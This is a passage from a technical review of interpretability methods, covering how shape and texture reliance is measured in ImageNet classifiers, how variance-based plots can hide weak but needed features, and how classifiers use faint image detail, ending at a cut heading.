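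A network can even prefer texture while depending more on shape. Suppose it recognises the shape in every ordinary photograph but the texture in only 20% of them. Removing texture still does no harm, but if shape is removed, the network has to guess on 80% of photographs. It depends far more on shape, yet its shape bias is still 0. The cue-conflict test couldn't detect this because Geirhos and colleagues used only textures that the networks already recognised.

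A network may also rely on one cue over another for reasons other than how informative they are. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network, and concludes that availability can outweigh predictive value.

### How well cue conflict measures preference

Cue-conflict pictures have problems even as a test of preference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the transferred texture often carries colour and pieces of contour. It also covers the background, so the texture's category fills more of the picture than the shape's. Consistent with this objection about the background, Geirhos and colleagues found in a control experiment that the networks' texture bias was weaker when the texture appeared only inside the object's silhouette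 and the background was white.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name both categories in each cue-conflict picture. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%, so the two cues weren't equally easy to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their ImageNet labels, only 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. The shape-bias formula counts only these matching answers, so it leaves out about three quarters of the total.

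The formula also does not measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that tests each cue separately. Half of its 6,000 images show white contours on black, for ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses. The other half show rearranged patches from inside the object, for ten categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. The score for each cue is

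sensitivity = average of 1/r,

where *r* is the position of the right label in the network's ranking of all its labels. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01.

A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, although it had a texture bias of 78% on the cue-conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues took the two scores from different categories, which they chose because one cue was distinctive. The scores show that the network can use either cue when it appears alone, but not that it depends equally on both in ordinary photographs.

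The separate scores reveal a weakness of the ratio: shape bias can rise because a network has become worse at using texture, even if it has become no better at using shape. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes (adversarial training). Its shape bias on cue-conflict pictures was 0.74, compared with 0.22 for the standard network, but its sensitivity to shape was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.56. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found a similar pattern in ResNet-34. Adversarial training raised its shape bias from 0.21 to 0.57, while its accuracy on edge drawings fell from 10.8% to 4.4%.

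A network can also ignore texture without using an object's overall shape. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) made sets of three images: an original photograph and two versions with the same local patterns but a scrambled overall structure. The task was to pick the odd one out, and a network's pick was the image whose final-layer activations differed most from those of the other two. People picked the original 85.5% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 picked it 69.4% of the time. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images picked it only 52.6% of the time, although it beat the other networks on cue conflict. Wen and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore style by using other local details.

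### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on each cue by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy remained. This is suppression, since some of the cue always survives. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

To suppress shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the patches. A 3 × 3 grid (patches about 75 pixels wide) was meant to disrupt global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid (patches about 37 pixels wide) was meant to disrupt local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges sharp by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. To suppress colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

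Twenty people took the same test. Each person saw only one version of any given photograph, for a fifth of a second, and picked a category from a list of names. Geirhos and colleagues had used icons instead of names, but Burgert and colleagues suspected that the icons steered people towards shape. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Suppressed cue | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with modern training | People |
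|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape (3 × 3 shuffle) | 83.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 shuffle) | 27.6% | 61.8% | 76.3% |
| Texture (bilateral filter) | 79.5% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| Colour (greyscale) | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.9% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the large difference between them shows that the training recipe also matters.

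Several checks support their ranking. Suppressing local shape reduced accuracy more than suppressing texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the ranking wasn't due to a few unusual categories. The team also suppressed two cues at once in a ResNet-50, on several sets of ordinary photographs, to test whether texture had looked unimportant only because the network could use colour instead. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to guessing when only colour remained.

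But the ranking of shape and texture depends on the size of the grid. Suppressing shape hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than suppressing texture with the 6 × 6 grid, but slightly less with the 3 × 3 grid. Someone who ran only the 3 × 3 test could have reported that the network relies a little more on texture.

The 6 × 6 shuffle may also do more damage than the filter. People lost 24% of their accuracy to the shuffle, but only 2% to the filter. Burgert and colleagues' image measurements also suggest that the shuffle is more damaging. Their shape score measures how closely an image's edges match those of the original, and their texture score combines local contrast with the amount of fine detail. The unaltered image scores 1 on both. The shuffle reduced the shape score to 0.18, while almost the same bilateral filter as in the main test reduced the texture score to 0.52.

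If we use people's accuracy to judge strength, the closest match for the texture filter is the 3 × 3 shuffle. People kept 97.9% and 96.5% of their accuracy in these two conditions, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 79.5% and 83.2%. On that comparison, the network depends on the two cues about equally. (The match is rough, because people were almost perfect in both conditions and may themselves depend on one cue more than the other.)

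Shuffling also adds straight lines where patches meet. Burgert and colleagues copied these lines onto unshuffled photographs to measure their effect alone. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.540 with only the lines and 0.069 with the full shuffle, so the lines may account for nearly half of the drop. Some of that half may still come from lost shape, because the lines also interrupt real contours.

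### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that when altering an image lowers a network's accuracy, the drop reflects both how much the network relies on a cue and how much useful information the alteration destroys. Measurements such as the shape score can't put two alterations on a common scale. For example, moving a photograph sideways by five pixels greatly lowers its shape score, although the object is still easy to recognise.

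They therefore propose the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. To calculate it, the experimenter does the following:

1. Shrink every image to 128 × 128 pixels and divide it in three ways, into a single region, a 2 × 2 grid and a 4 × 4 grid, which gives 21 regions.
2. In each region and colour channel, measure the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations with a fixed formula (a wavelet-packet transform). Take the logarithm of one plus each strength and join the results into one long list of numbers per image.
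3. Using only the unaltered images, standardise these numbers and reduce them to at most 512 principal components. Then use linear discriminant analysis to find up to 15 directions that best separate the 16 categories.
4. Place the altered images in the same 15-dimensional space, without refitting anything.
5. Calculate how well the categories separate, before and after the alteration:

J = S_B / S_W and SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean.

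S_B measures the spread between categories. For each category, it takes the squared distance from the category's average to the overall average, multiplies this by the number of images in the category, and adds up the results. S_W measures the spread within categories, and is the sum of each image's squared distance from its own category's average. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to S_W to avoid dividing by zero.)

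Suppose that, along one direction, one category has the values −3 and −1 and another has 1 and 3. Their averages are −2 and 2, so S_B = 2·4 + 2·4 = 16, S_W = 4·1 = 4, and J = 16/4 = 4. The alteration moves the first category's values to −2 and 0 and the second's to 0 and 2. The averages are now −1 and 1, so S_B falls to 4, S_W is still 4, and J = 1. The SDI is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so the categories have lost three quarters of their separation.

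Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark of 800 photographs in the same way as Burgert and colleagues. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. They tested each at many strengths and compared the results where blur and distortion had similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

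### Did the matching change the answer?

This result contradicts the one from Burgert and colleagues, but matching isn't the only difference between the two studies. Jiang and colleagues also replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. The table shows how much accuracy the networks kept under one representative setting of each, before any matching.

| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
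|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |

Before matching, four of the five networks already lost more from blur. Matching brought EfficientNet's result into agreement with theirs, but for those four the new alterations alone were enough to produce the texture result. Applying the SDI to the original alterations (patch shuffling and the bilateral filter) would separate the two changes by showing whether the order still reverses.

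Blur is also a poor way to isolate texture, because it removes fine detail of every kind. At the representative setting, two measures of how well the edges matched the original fell to 0.79 and 0.57. If a network depends on small pieces of contour, as Burgert and colleagues believe, blur will hurt it even if texture doesn't matter. Grid distortion, by contrast, may leave much of the local shape usable, because it bends contours without breaking them.

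The index's fixed formula also may not capture the information that a trained network uses. Jiang and colleagues tried three other measures of separation and got broadly similar trends, which shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact ratio *J*.

The SDI also does not detect changes that affect all images alike. If an alteration halves every value in the 15-dimensional space, S_B and S_W both fall to a quarter, *J* stays the same and the SDI is 0. A network trained only on sharp photographs could still fail on such images because they differ from its training images. Blur weakens fine detail in every photograph, so this difference may cause some of the accuracy loss at a given SDI.

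Another possible problem is overfitting. Jiang and colleagues fitted the 15 directions to the same 800 unaltered images they used to calculate J_clean. With up to 512 components and only 800 images, some of the original separation may be due to chance, and even a harmless alteration could then appear to destroy much of it. Fitting the directions on one set of photographs and calculating both values of *J* on another would fix this.

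Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, dataset and reference features they tested, and say that the index doesn't guarantee a clean separation of shape from texture.

### What the tests show together

The table gives results for ResNet-50s trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The teams didn't all use the same copy of the network, so small differences between rows mean little.

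| Test | Result | Apparent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (Geirhos and colleagues) | 22% shape, 78% texture | Texture |
| Each cue alone (Kim and colleagues) | 0.563 for shape, 0.568 for texture | Equal |
| 3 × 3 shuffle or bilateral filter (Burgert and colleagues) | Keeps 83% or 80% | About equal |
| 6 × 6 shuffle or bilateral filter (Burgert and colleagues) | Keeps 28% or 80% | Shape |
| Grid distortion or Gaussian blur, one setting each (Jiang and colleagues) | Keeps 72% or 64% | Texture |
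| Grid distortion or Gaussian blur at similar SDI (Jiang and colleagues) | Keeps less under blur | Texture |

These results don't support a general claim that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks rely more on shape or more on texture, but they do support narrower claims. A standard ResNet-50 usually follows texture when the two cues conflict, but it can also recognise many objects from contours alone. On ordinary photographs, it loses more accuracy than people do when surfaces are smoothed, and far more when the image is cut into small pieces.

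The two suppression studies may contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The 6 × 6 shuffle and Gaussian blur both damage small contours, and the networks performed much worse under them. The 3 × 3 shuffle and grid distortion leave more of the small contours intact, and ResNet-50 performed better under those. This would make sense if standard convolutional networks depend heavily on fine local detail, including short pieces of contour and surface texture, and less on how the parts of an object fit together. But none of these experiments separates short contours from texture cleanly enough to confirm it.

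Any such claim also applies only to networks with similar training. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained from scratch on aerial photographs relied more on texture and less on local shape than those trained on everyday photographs. This is plausible, since many of the aerial categories, such as fields and residential areas, look like textures from above.

### A procedure for matching removal strength

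The same problem arises whenever someone compares features that need different kinds of removal, such as a word's meaning and its position in a sentence. These steps reduce it:

1. Say exactly what counts as each feature, and choose at least two ways to suppress each one. "Shape" could mean an outline, a short contour or the arrangement of parts, and a network may depend on these to different degrees.
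2. Measure how much each alteration weakens its target and how much it damages the other feature. Reject alterations that do about as much harm to the other feature as to the target.
3. Test a range of strengths, from barely noticeable to severe, and record the network's performance at each one.
4. Choose a yardstick for the information that remains, and don't base it on the network under test. It could be people's accuracy, the SDI on new images, or the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the altered images, much as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues retrained networks after deleting pixels.
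5. Compare the network's performance only where the yardstick gives the same value for both features.
6. Add a control for side effects, such as grid lines on an unshuffled photograph.
7. Repeat the comparison with another yardstick and another pair of alterations.

Here is an invented example in which the yardstick is a new classifier, trained separately for each condition.

| Condition | New classifier's accuracy | Tested network's accuracy |
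|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 90% | 70% |
| Strong blur | 80% | 50% |
| Mild distortion | 90% | 80% |
| Strong distortion | 70% | 40% |

The network's accuracy is 50% under strong blur and 40% under strong distortion, but this difference alone doesn't show that the network depends more on shape, because strong distortion also destroys more information. Even a classifier trained on strongly distorted images reaches only 70%.

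When the new classifier scores 90% under both blur and distortion, the tested network scores 70% under blur and 80% under distortion, so it depends more on texture. When strong blur lowers the new classifier's score to 80%, the tested network scores 50%. No distortion setting gives the new classifier exactly 80%, but halfway between the mild and strong settings we would expect the tested network to score about 60%, so texture again matters more. We have no blur results for comparison below 80%, and extending the blur curve to 70% would be a guess.

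If the importance ranking of shape and texture changes with the measure or the alteration used, the experimenter should report each result with the conditions that produced it, because an average would hide the disagreement.

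## Why plots of the strongest features can miss weak ones the network needs

One layer of a network may have hundreds or thousands of units, but a plot has only two or three axes, so it has to leave out most of the layer. The usual methods keep what varies most. In the two-feature network with hand-picked weights, a plot of the first principal component would have hidden half the signal. Trained networks can develop the same imbalance.

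In this section, "feature" means a property of the input, except where the text says that it means a direction.

### How common pictures favour high variance

A principal-component plot shows only the first two or three components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. A feature that shifts the activations only slightly will usually fall on a later component, which the plot omits.

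Similarity matrices are also weighted toward strong features, though this is harder to see. To build one, a researcher measures the distance between a network's activations for every pair of inputs and puts the distances in a grid. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by correlating their grids.

Suppose a network stores two independent yes-or-no features, A and B, in directions at right angles, and A has ten times the variance of B. The squared distance between two inputs is 10 if they differ only in A, 1 if they differ only in B, 11 if they differ in both, and 0 if they differ in neither. Over random pairs of inputs, these distances correlate at 0.995 with those of a network that stores only A, but at 0.10 with those of a network that stores only B. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would therefore make the network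 look almost identical to one that stores only A.

t-SNE, another popular method, arranges points on the page so that inputs with similar activations end up close together. Because it concentrates on near neighbours, it can reveal a low-variance feature that splits a cluster cleanly in two. But each added yes-or-no feature can double the number of clusters, and a viewer who doesn't know what to look for may not notice what separates them.

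Sparse autoencoders, which supply the features for many recent plots, also favour high-variance directions. They are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, and leaving out a direction adds its variance to that error. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite observations of a place into a list of numbers. For five of the six leading principal components, the best match among the autoencoder's 1,024 directions belonged to one of its six strongest latents, with a cosine similarity between 0.51 and 0.79. These latents mainly encoded where on Earth a place was.

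### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether variance reflects a feature's role in a trained network. They trained small networks to report two features of a string of random bits:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of one bit. The hard feature is 1 if the sum of four other bits is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any one of the four bits changes the hard feature's value, so the network has to combine all of them. The remaining bits are noise.

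Each network had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and a separate output for each feature. The features were independent, and each determined only its own output, so they had the same role in the task. After training, the networks computed both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues measured a feature's share of the variance by using linear regression to predict the activations in the last hidden layer from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

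A little algebra shows what a tenfold difference means. Let *d* be the average activation when a feature is 1 minus the average when it is 0. If both values are equally common, the two averages lie half of *d* on either side of the overall average, so

share of variance = |d|² / (4 · total variance).

The easy feature's *d* must therefore be about √10 (3.2) times as long as the hard feature's. The output layer can compensate by giving the hard feature larger weights, as the two-feature network did when it magnified its smaller unit.

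When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible influence on the plot and appeared only on the third component. Each easy feature they added moved it one component later, so with four easy features it appeared on the sixth. In t-SNE plots the hard feature was clearly visible alongside one easy feature, but with four it would have been difficult to spot without labels.

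They then ablated the layer by keeping only its top principal components. With two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The output layer had learned to read the full activations, so it may need more components than a person needs to see the feature in a plot. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

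They also added multiples of each feature's *d* to the activations. This could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing any answer about the other feature, unless the push along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. A much smaller push was enough to flip the answers about the hard feature. So the hard feature's low variance didn't mean that the network made little use of it.

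The similarity analyses were misleading in the way the example with A and B suggests. In the 2025 follow-up, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other.

### What gives a feature more variance

Networks learn easy features sooner, but this seems to explain only part of why those features have more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance. In ordinary training, the easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest.

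Another possible cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, "exactly one of X and Y is 1" can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations, which a regression on the final answer misses.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore replaced the hard feature's value in the regression with a separate indicator for every possible pattern of the bits behind it. Four bits have 16 patterns, and any function of the bits is a weighted sum of the 16 indicators. A large gap between the two features remained when the network learned them together. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly ahead.

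So both explanations seem to contribute, but this measure favors the hard feature because it counts every trace of the four bits, including leftover traces that the network doesn't use. Even before training, the patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did.

Features with the value 1 in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features with the value 1 in half of them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more updates during training and so are learned earlier. But part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A feature present in a fraction *p* of examples contributes p(1 − p)·|d|² to the variance, which is 0.09·|d|² for the rare feature and 0.25·|d|² for the common one. The rare feature would therefore explain only 36% as much variance even if the network represented both with a *d* of the same length.

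In transformers that output several features in sequence, those that came earlier in the sequence generally had more variance in the layer just before the output. Variance also depended on the number of possible answers. In a task on English sentences, a noun's identity had much more variance in that layer than whether it was singular or plural.

An easier feature doesn't always account for more variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour, the easiest of the three, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which also add each block's input to its output, shape accounted for the most, although these networks too learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained three objects, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in ResNets.

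The training method can also change which feature has more variance. Most of the small networks trained on bits used plain gradient descent. With Adam and moderate dropout, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one, but only at the very end of training. The easy feature still had more variance when accuracy on the hard one was between 90% and 95%. In transformers trained on sequence tasks, the easy feature had more variance at every dropout level tested.

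These exceptions rule out a simple correction, such as multiplying the variance of every complex feature by ten. The right factor would depend on the architecture, the training and the other features, and someone studying an unfamiliar network usually doesn't know which features it computes.

### Naturally trained networks

Lampinen and colleagues deliberately gave their features equal roles. In a network trained on real data, the features with the most variance might also matter most, and a plot of the strongest features would then be a better guide to which features the network depends on.

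Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, offer some support for this. (Lampinen and Hermann worked on this study too.) They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and split the activations just before its output into 10,000 features, which here are directions. They scored complexity as

complexity = 1 − average over layers of how well a linear probe can predict the feature from that layer.

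The score is low for a feature that probes can read from the early layers onwards, such as a patch of sky, and high for one that appears only near the end, such as whiskers or insect legs. The measure of importance is the average size of gradient times activation for the predicted class's logit. Because the last step of this network is linear, this matches the effect of setting the feature to zero.

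After the first pass through the training data, a feature's complexity had no clear relation to its importance. By the end of training, simpler features tended to be more important. But performance still fell noticeably when Fel and colleagues progressively removed the most complex features. They call these complex features "support features" because each has little importance alone but they matter together. Complex features also tended to be stored less redundantly, which may be why the rest of the network couldn't make up for their loss.

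This importance score only approximates dependence. A feature that raises every class's logit by the same amount would score highly, but removing it wouldn't change the network's answer. The score also rises with how often a feature occurs, as Fel and colleagues note, so a feature needed for a few rare images will rank low. They measured complexity rather than variance, so the study doesn't directly show that high-variance features matter more.

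Studies of other networks also find that variance and use are related but not the same. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how strongly the MLP layers of a language model amplify about 1,000 directions in each block (one attention layer and one MLP layer). The rank correlation between amplification and variance ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across blocks. Amplification doesn't prove that the model needs a direction, but the two are probably related.

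In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues looked for the direction in the 256-number summary to which the direction head was most sensitive. Its cosine similarities with the first two principal components were 0.62 and 0.52. Principal components are at right angles, so the squares of these numbers can be added, and about 65% of the direction's squared length lies in the plane of a two-component plot. The plot would show much, but not all, of what the head responds to.

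*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, shows a stronger mismatch. The researchers chose directions by their average effect on the words a model produces now or later. When they suppressed activity along these directions, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning that it had to do internally. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in a set of concept vectors, the part along these directions held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet changing it affected the tested task more than changing the rest.

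Some auditing methods still use variance to measure importance. *ICON decomposition* (2026) calculates the share of a layer's variance that each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues trained ten skin-cancer classifiers on images in which a microscope artefact was increasingly associated with melanoma. As the classifiers came to rely more on the artefact, its share of the measured importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. For a classifier that had never seen the artefact in training, the share stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

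Variance can track dependence when the researcher compares one concept across similar networks, particularly at the output, where it measures how much the network's answer varies. Comparing different concepts inside a hidden layer is riskier. Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated images, but they took as ground truth the share of a layer's variance that changed when they intervened on a concept. By that standard, the easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network would be about ten times as important as the hard one.

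### Keeping 95% of GPT-2's variance

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from fraQtl, a model-compression company. GPT-2 passes a list of 768 numbers from block to block. Salfati computed the principal components of these numbers, kept only the leading ones in blocks 3 to 8, and measured the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss. A model with a perplexity of 47 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 47 tokens.

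| Dimensions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |

The table is good evidence that a projection can keep a high share of the variance and still lose what the model needs. Deleting even the last 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity. Salfati tested on only 16 samples of text, but sampling error is unlikely to explain effects this large.

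Salfati goes further and concludes that the high-variance directions aren't the computationally important ones. The projection can't show this, because it keeps 8 dimensions and deletes the other 760. A model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would probably fail with almost any 8 dimensions, including the 8 most important. Testing the claim would require deleting only the top 8 and comparing the damage with that from deleting other sets of 8.

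The projection is also severe and affects several blocks, so errors from one can build up in the next, and later blocks receive activations unlike any in training. Salfati found this problem in separate experiments when replacing several blocks with linear approximations. The percentages may also mislead, since a few units in language models can have very large activations and account for most of the variance. In GPT-2, two dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance after block 3.

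Salfati proposes the formula

importance = variance × sensitivity.

The formula works in the two-feature network if sensitivity is the output's squared gradient, because 100 × 0.1² and 1 × 1² both equal 1, the error from ablation. For GPT-2, however, Salfati reports that sensitivity to small amounts of noise was about the same in all 768 dimensions. If so, the formula makes importance as concentrated as variance, with about 95% of it in the top 8 dimensions. Salfati instead concludes that importance is spread broadly. The spread may be real, but then it must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the combined effect of deleting hundreds of directions at once.

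Salfati also compared directions in Mistral 7B, a larger language model. The 128 directions in a middle block that best predicted the final block's output overlapped by only 4% with the top 128 principal components. Two random sets of 128 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on average, so variance seems to have been almost no help in finding the predictive directions. But Salfati fitted them on 8,192 tokens, only twice the number of dimensions, so some of the directions may reflect noise.

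### Whether "bias" is the right word

Lampinen and colleagues discuss an objection to calling the uneven variances a bias, which is that they arise from real differences between the features and have real effects. For example, changing the network's answer about the easy feature takes a larger push. The researchers also trained new classifiers on a trained network's activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

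They reply that the uneven variances, whatever we call them, bias the conclusions people draw from common analyses. This seems right, and it suggests reserving the word "bias" for those conclusions. Nothing requires two equally useful features to have equal variance, so the unevenness isn't a fault in the network, but a researcher would be wrong to read it as a difference in how much the network depends on each feature.

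Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of variance, wouldn't help because it would fill the plot with noise. In the network with two outputs, the final step uses only two weighted sums of the 64 units, so 62 dimensions of the layer can't affect the answer.

Interventions don't require assuming that variance equals importance, but they can still give an incomplete account. Researchers often choose what to intervene on from a principal-component plot or a regression, so they may confirm that the easy feature affects the output and never test the hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of another.

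### Ablating what the plot leaves out

Someone who publishes a plot of a layer can check it with two ablations. Let μ be the layer's average activation, and let *P* keep only the part of a vector that lies along the displayed directions. The experimenter runs the network with each of these replacements:

displayed part only: h′ = μ + P(h − μ)

remainder only: h′ = h − P(h − μ)

Both replace the missing part with its average. The results have four possible readings.

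| Without the displayed part | Without the remainder | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Performance falls | Performance holds | The displayed part is enough on this test, and the network needs it |
| Performance falls | Performance falls | The network needs something from both |
| Performance holds | Performance falls | The plot shows something the network can do without |
| Performance holds | Performance holds | Either part can stand in for the other, or the task doesn't depend on this layer |

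The experimenter should score each output separately, since an average over the easy and hard features would partly hide the loss of the hard one.

In a large model, the remainder is so big that deleting all of it will nearly always do harm. An experimenter can learn more by dividing the components into bands and removing one band from one block at a time. For GPT-2, the bands could be components 1 to 8, 9 to 64, 65 to 256, and 257 to 768. If removing components 65 to 256 alone raises the loss sharply, the model depends on directions that hold less than 1% of the variance. If no single band matters, the experimenter should also remove bands together.

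This locates the missing information but doesn't identify it. To find out what a band holds, the experimenter can rank its directions by how strongly they affect the output, much as Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did for the direction head, and then look at which inputs have high or low values along the highest-ranked ones.

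## Testing whether ordinary image classifiers use detail that people cannot see

Like a layer of activations, a photograph has a few strong components and many weak ones. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Wide waves (low spatial frequency) make up the broad patches of a scene, and narrow waves (high frequency) make up its fine detail. In natural photographs, a wave's energy is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the energy. People barely notice when the finest waves are missing.

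Singular value decomposition (SVD) is another way to sort an image by strength. It treats one colour channel of 224 × 224 pixels as a table of numbers *A* and writes it as

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₂₂₄u₂₂₄v₂₂₄ᵀ.

Each term multiplies a column pattern *u* by a row pattern *v* and scales the result by its strength σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and keeping only the first *k* gives the rank-*k* image. The weak terms mostly hold fine detail, but a term's strength is only loosely related to how fine its detail is. For example, a picture of very thin vertical stripes has a high frequency but needs only one term, because all its rows are the same.

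Three tests can show whether faint detail matters to a naturally trained classifier (one trained without adversarial examples). Training a new network on the detail alone shows whether the detail is useful. Removing it from the test images shows whether an existing network depends on it. Removing it from the training images shows whether a new network can do without it. In this section, "feature" means a property of the input.

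### Training on the faint detail alone

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on filtered photographs. Their high-pass filter kept a square block of the highest frequencies and set the rest to zero. The resulting images were nearly invisible until the team rescaled the pixels, but the network still reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With a low-pass filter that left only blobs of colour, accuracy was just over 30%.

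Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, ran a harder test on CIFAR-10, deleting the strongest SVD terms from the training images but leaving the test images intact. Accuracy was 31.7% with two terms deleted, 28.0% with three and 11.2% with ten, compared with 10% for random guessing. These low scores may understate how informative the weak terms are, because the test images contained strong components that were missing from the training images.

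Both experiments show that faint detail helps predict the label. But the networks in these experiments had nothing else to learn from, so the results don't show what a network trained on ordinary photographs uses.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, came closer to that question. An adversarial example is an image with a small, calculated change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such changes work because they alter features that really do predict the label. For two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and −1, and a feature *f* scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, they define

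usefulness = E[ y·f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ],

where E is the average over images and δ is any change to the image within a set size limit. A feature is useful and non-robust if its usefulness is positive but its robust usefulness is negative. Suppose *f* equals the label on every image, so its usefulness is 1. If the permitted change can shift *f* by 0.1, its robust usefulness is 0.9. If the change can shift *f* by 1.5, its robust usefulness is −0.5, and an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class.

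To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled each changed image with its target class and trained a new network on the results. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they limited the change to a Euclidean length of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, that is about 0.009 each, or about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. To a person, the new training set would look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

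In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every picture of a given class had the same wrong label. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images with the correct labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
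| Changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

### Robust-feature leakage

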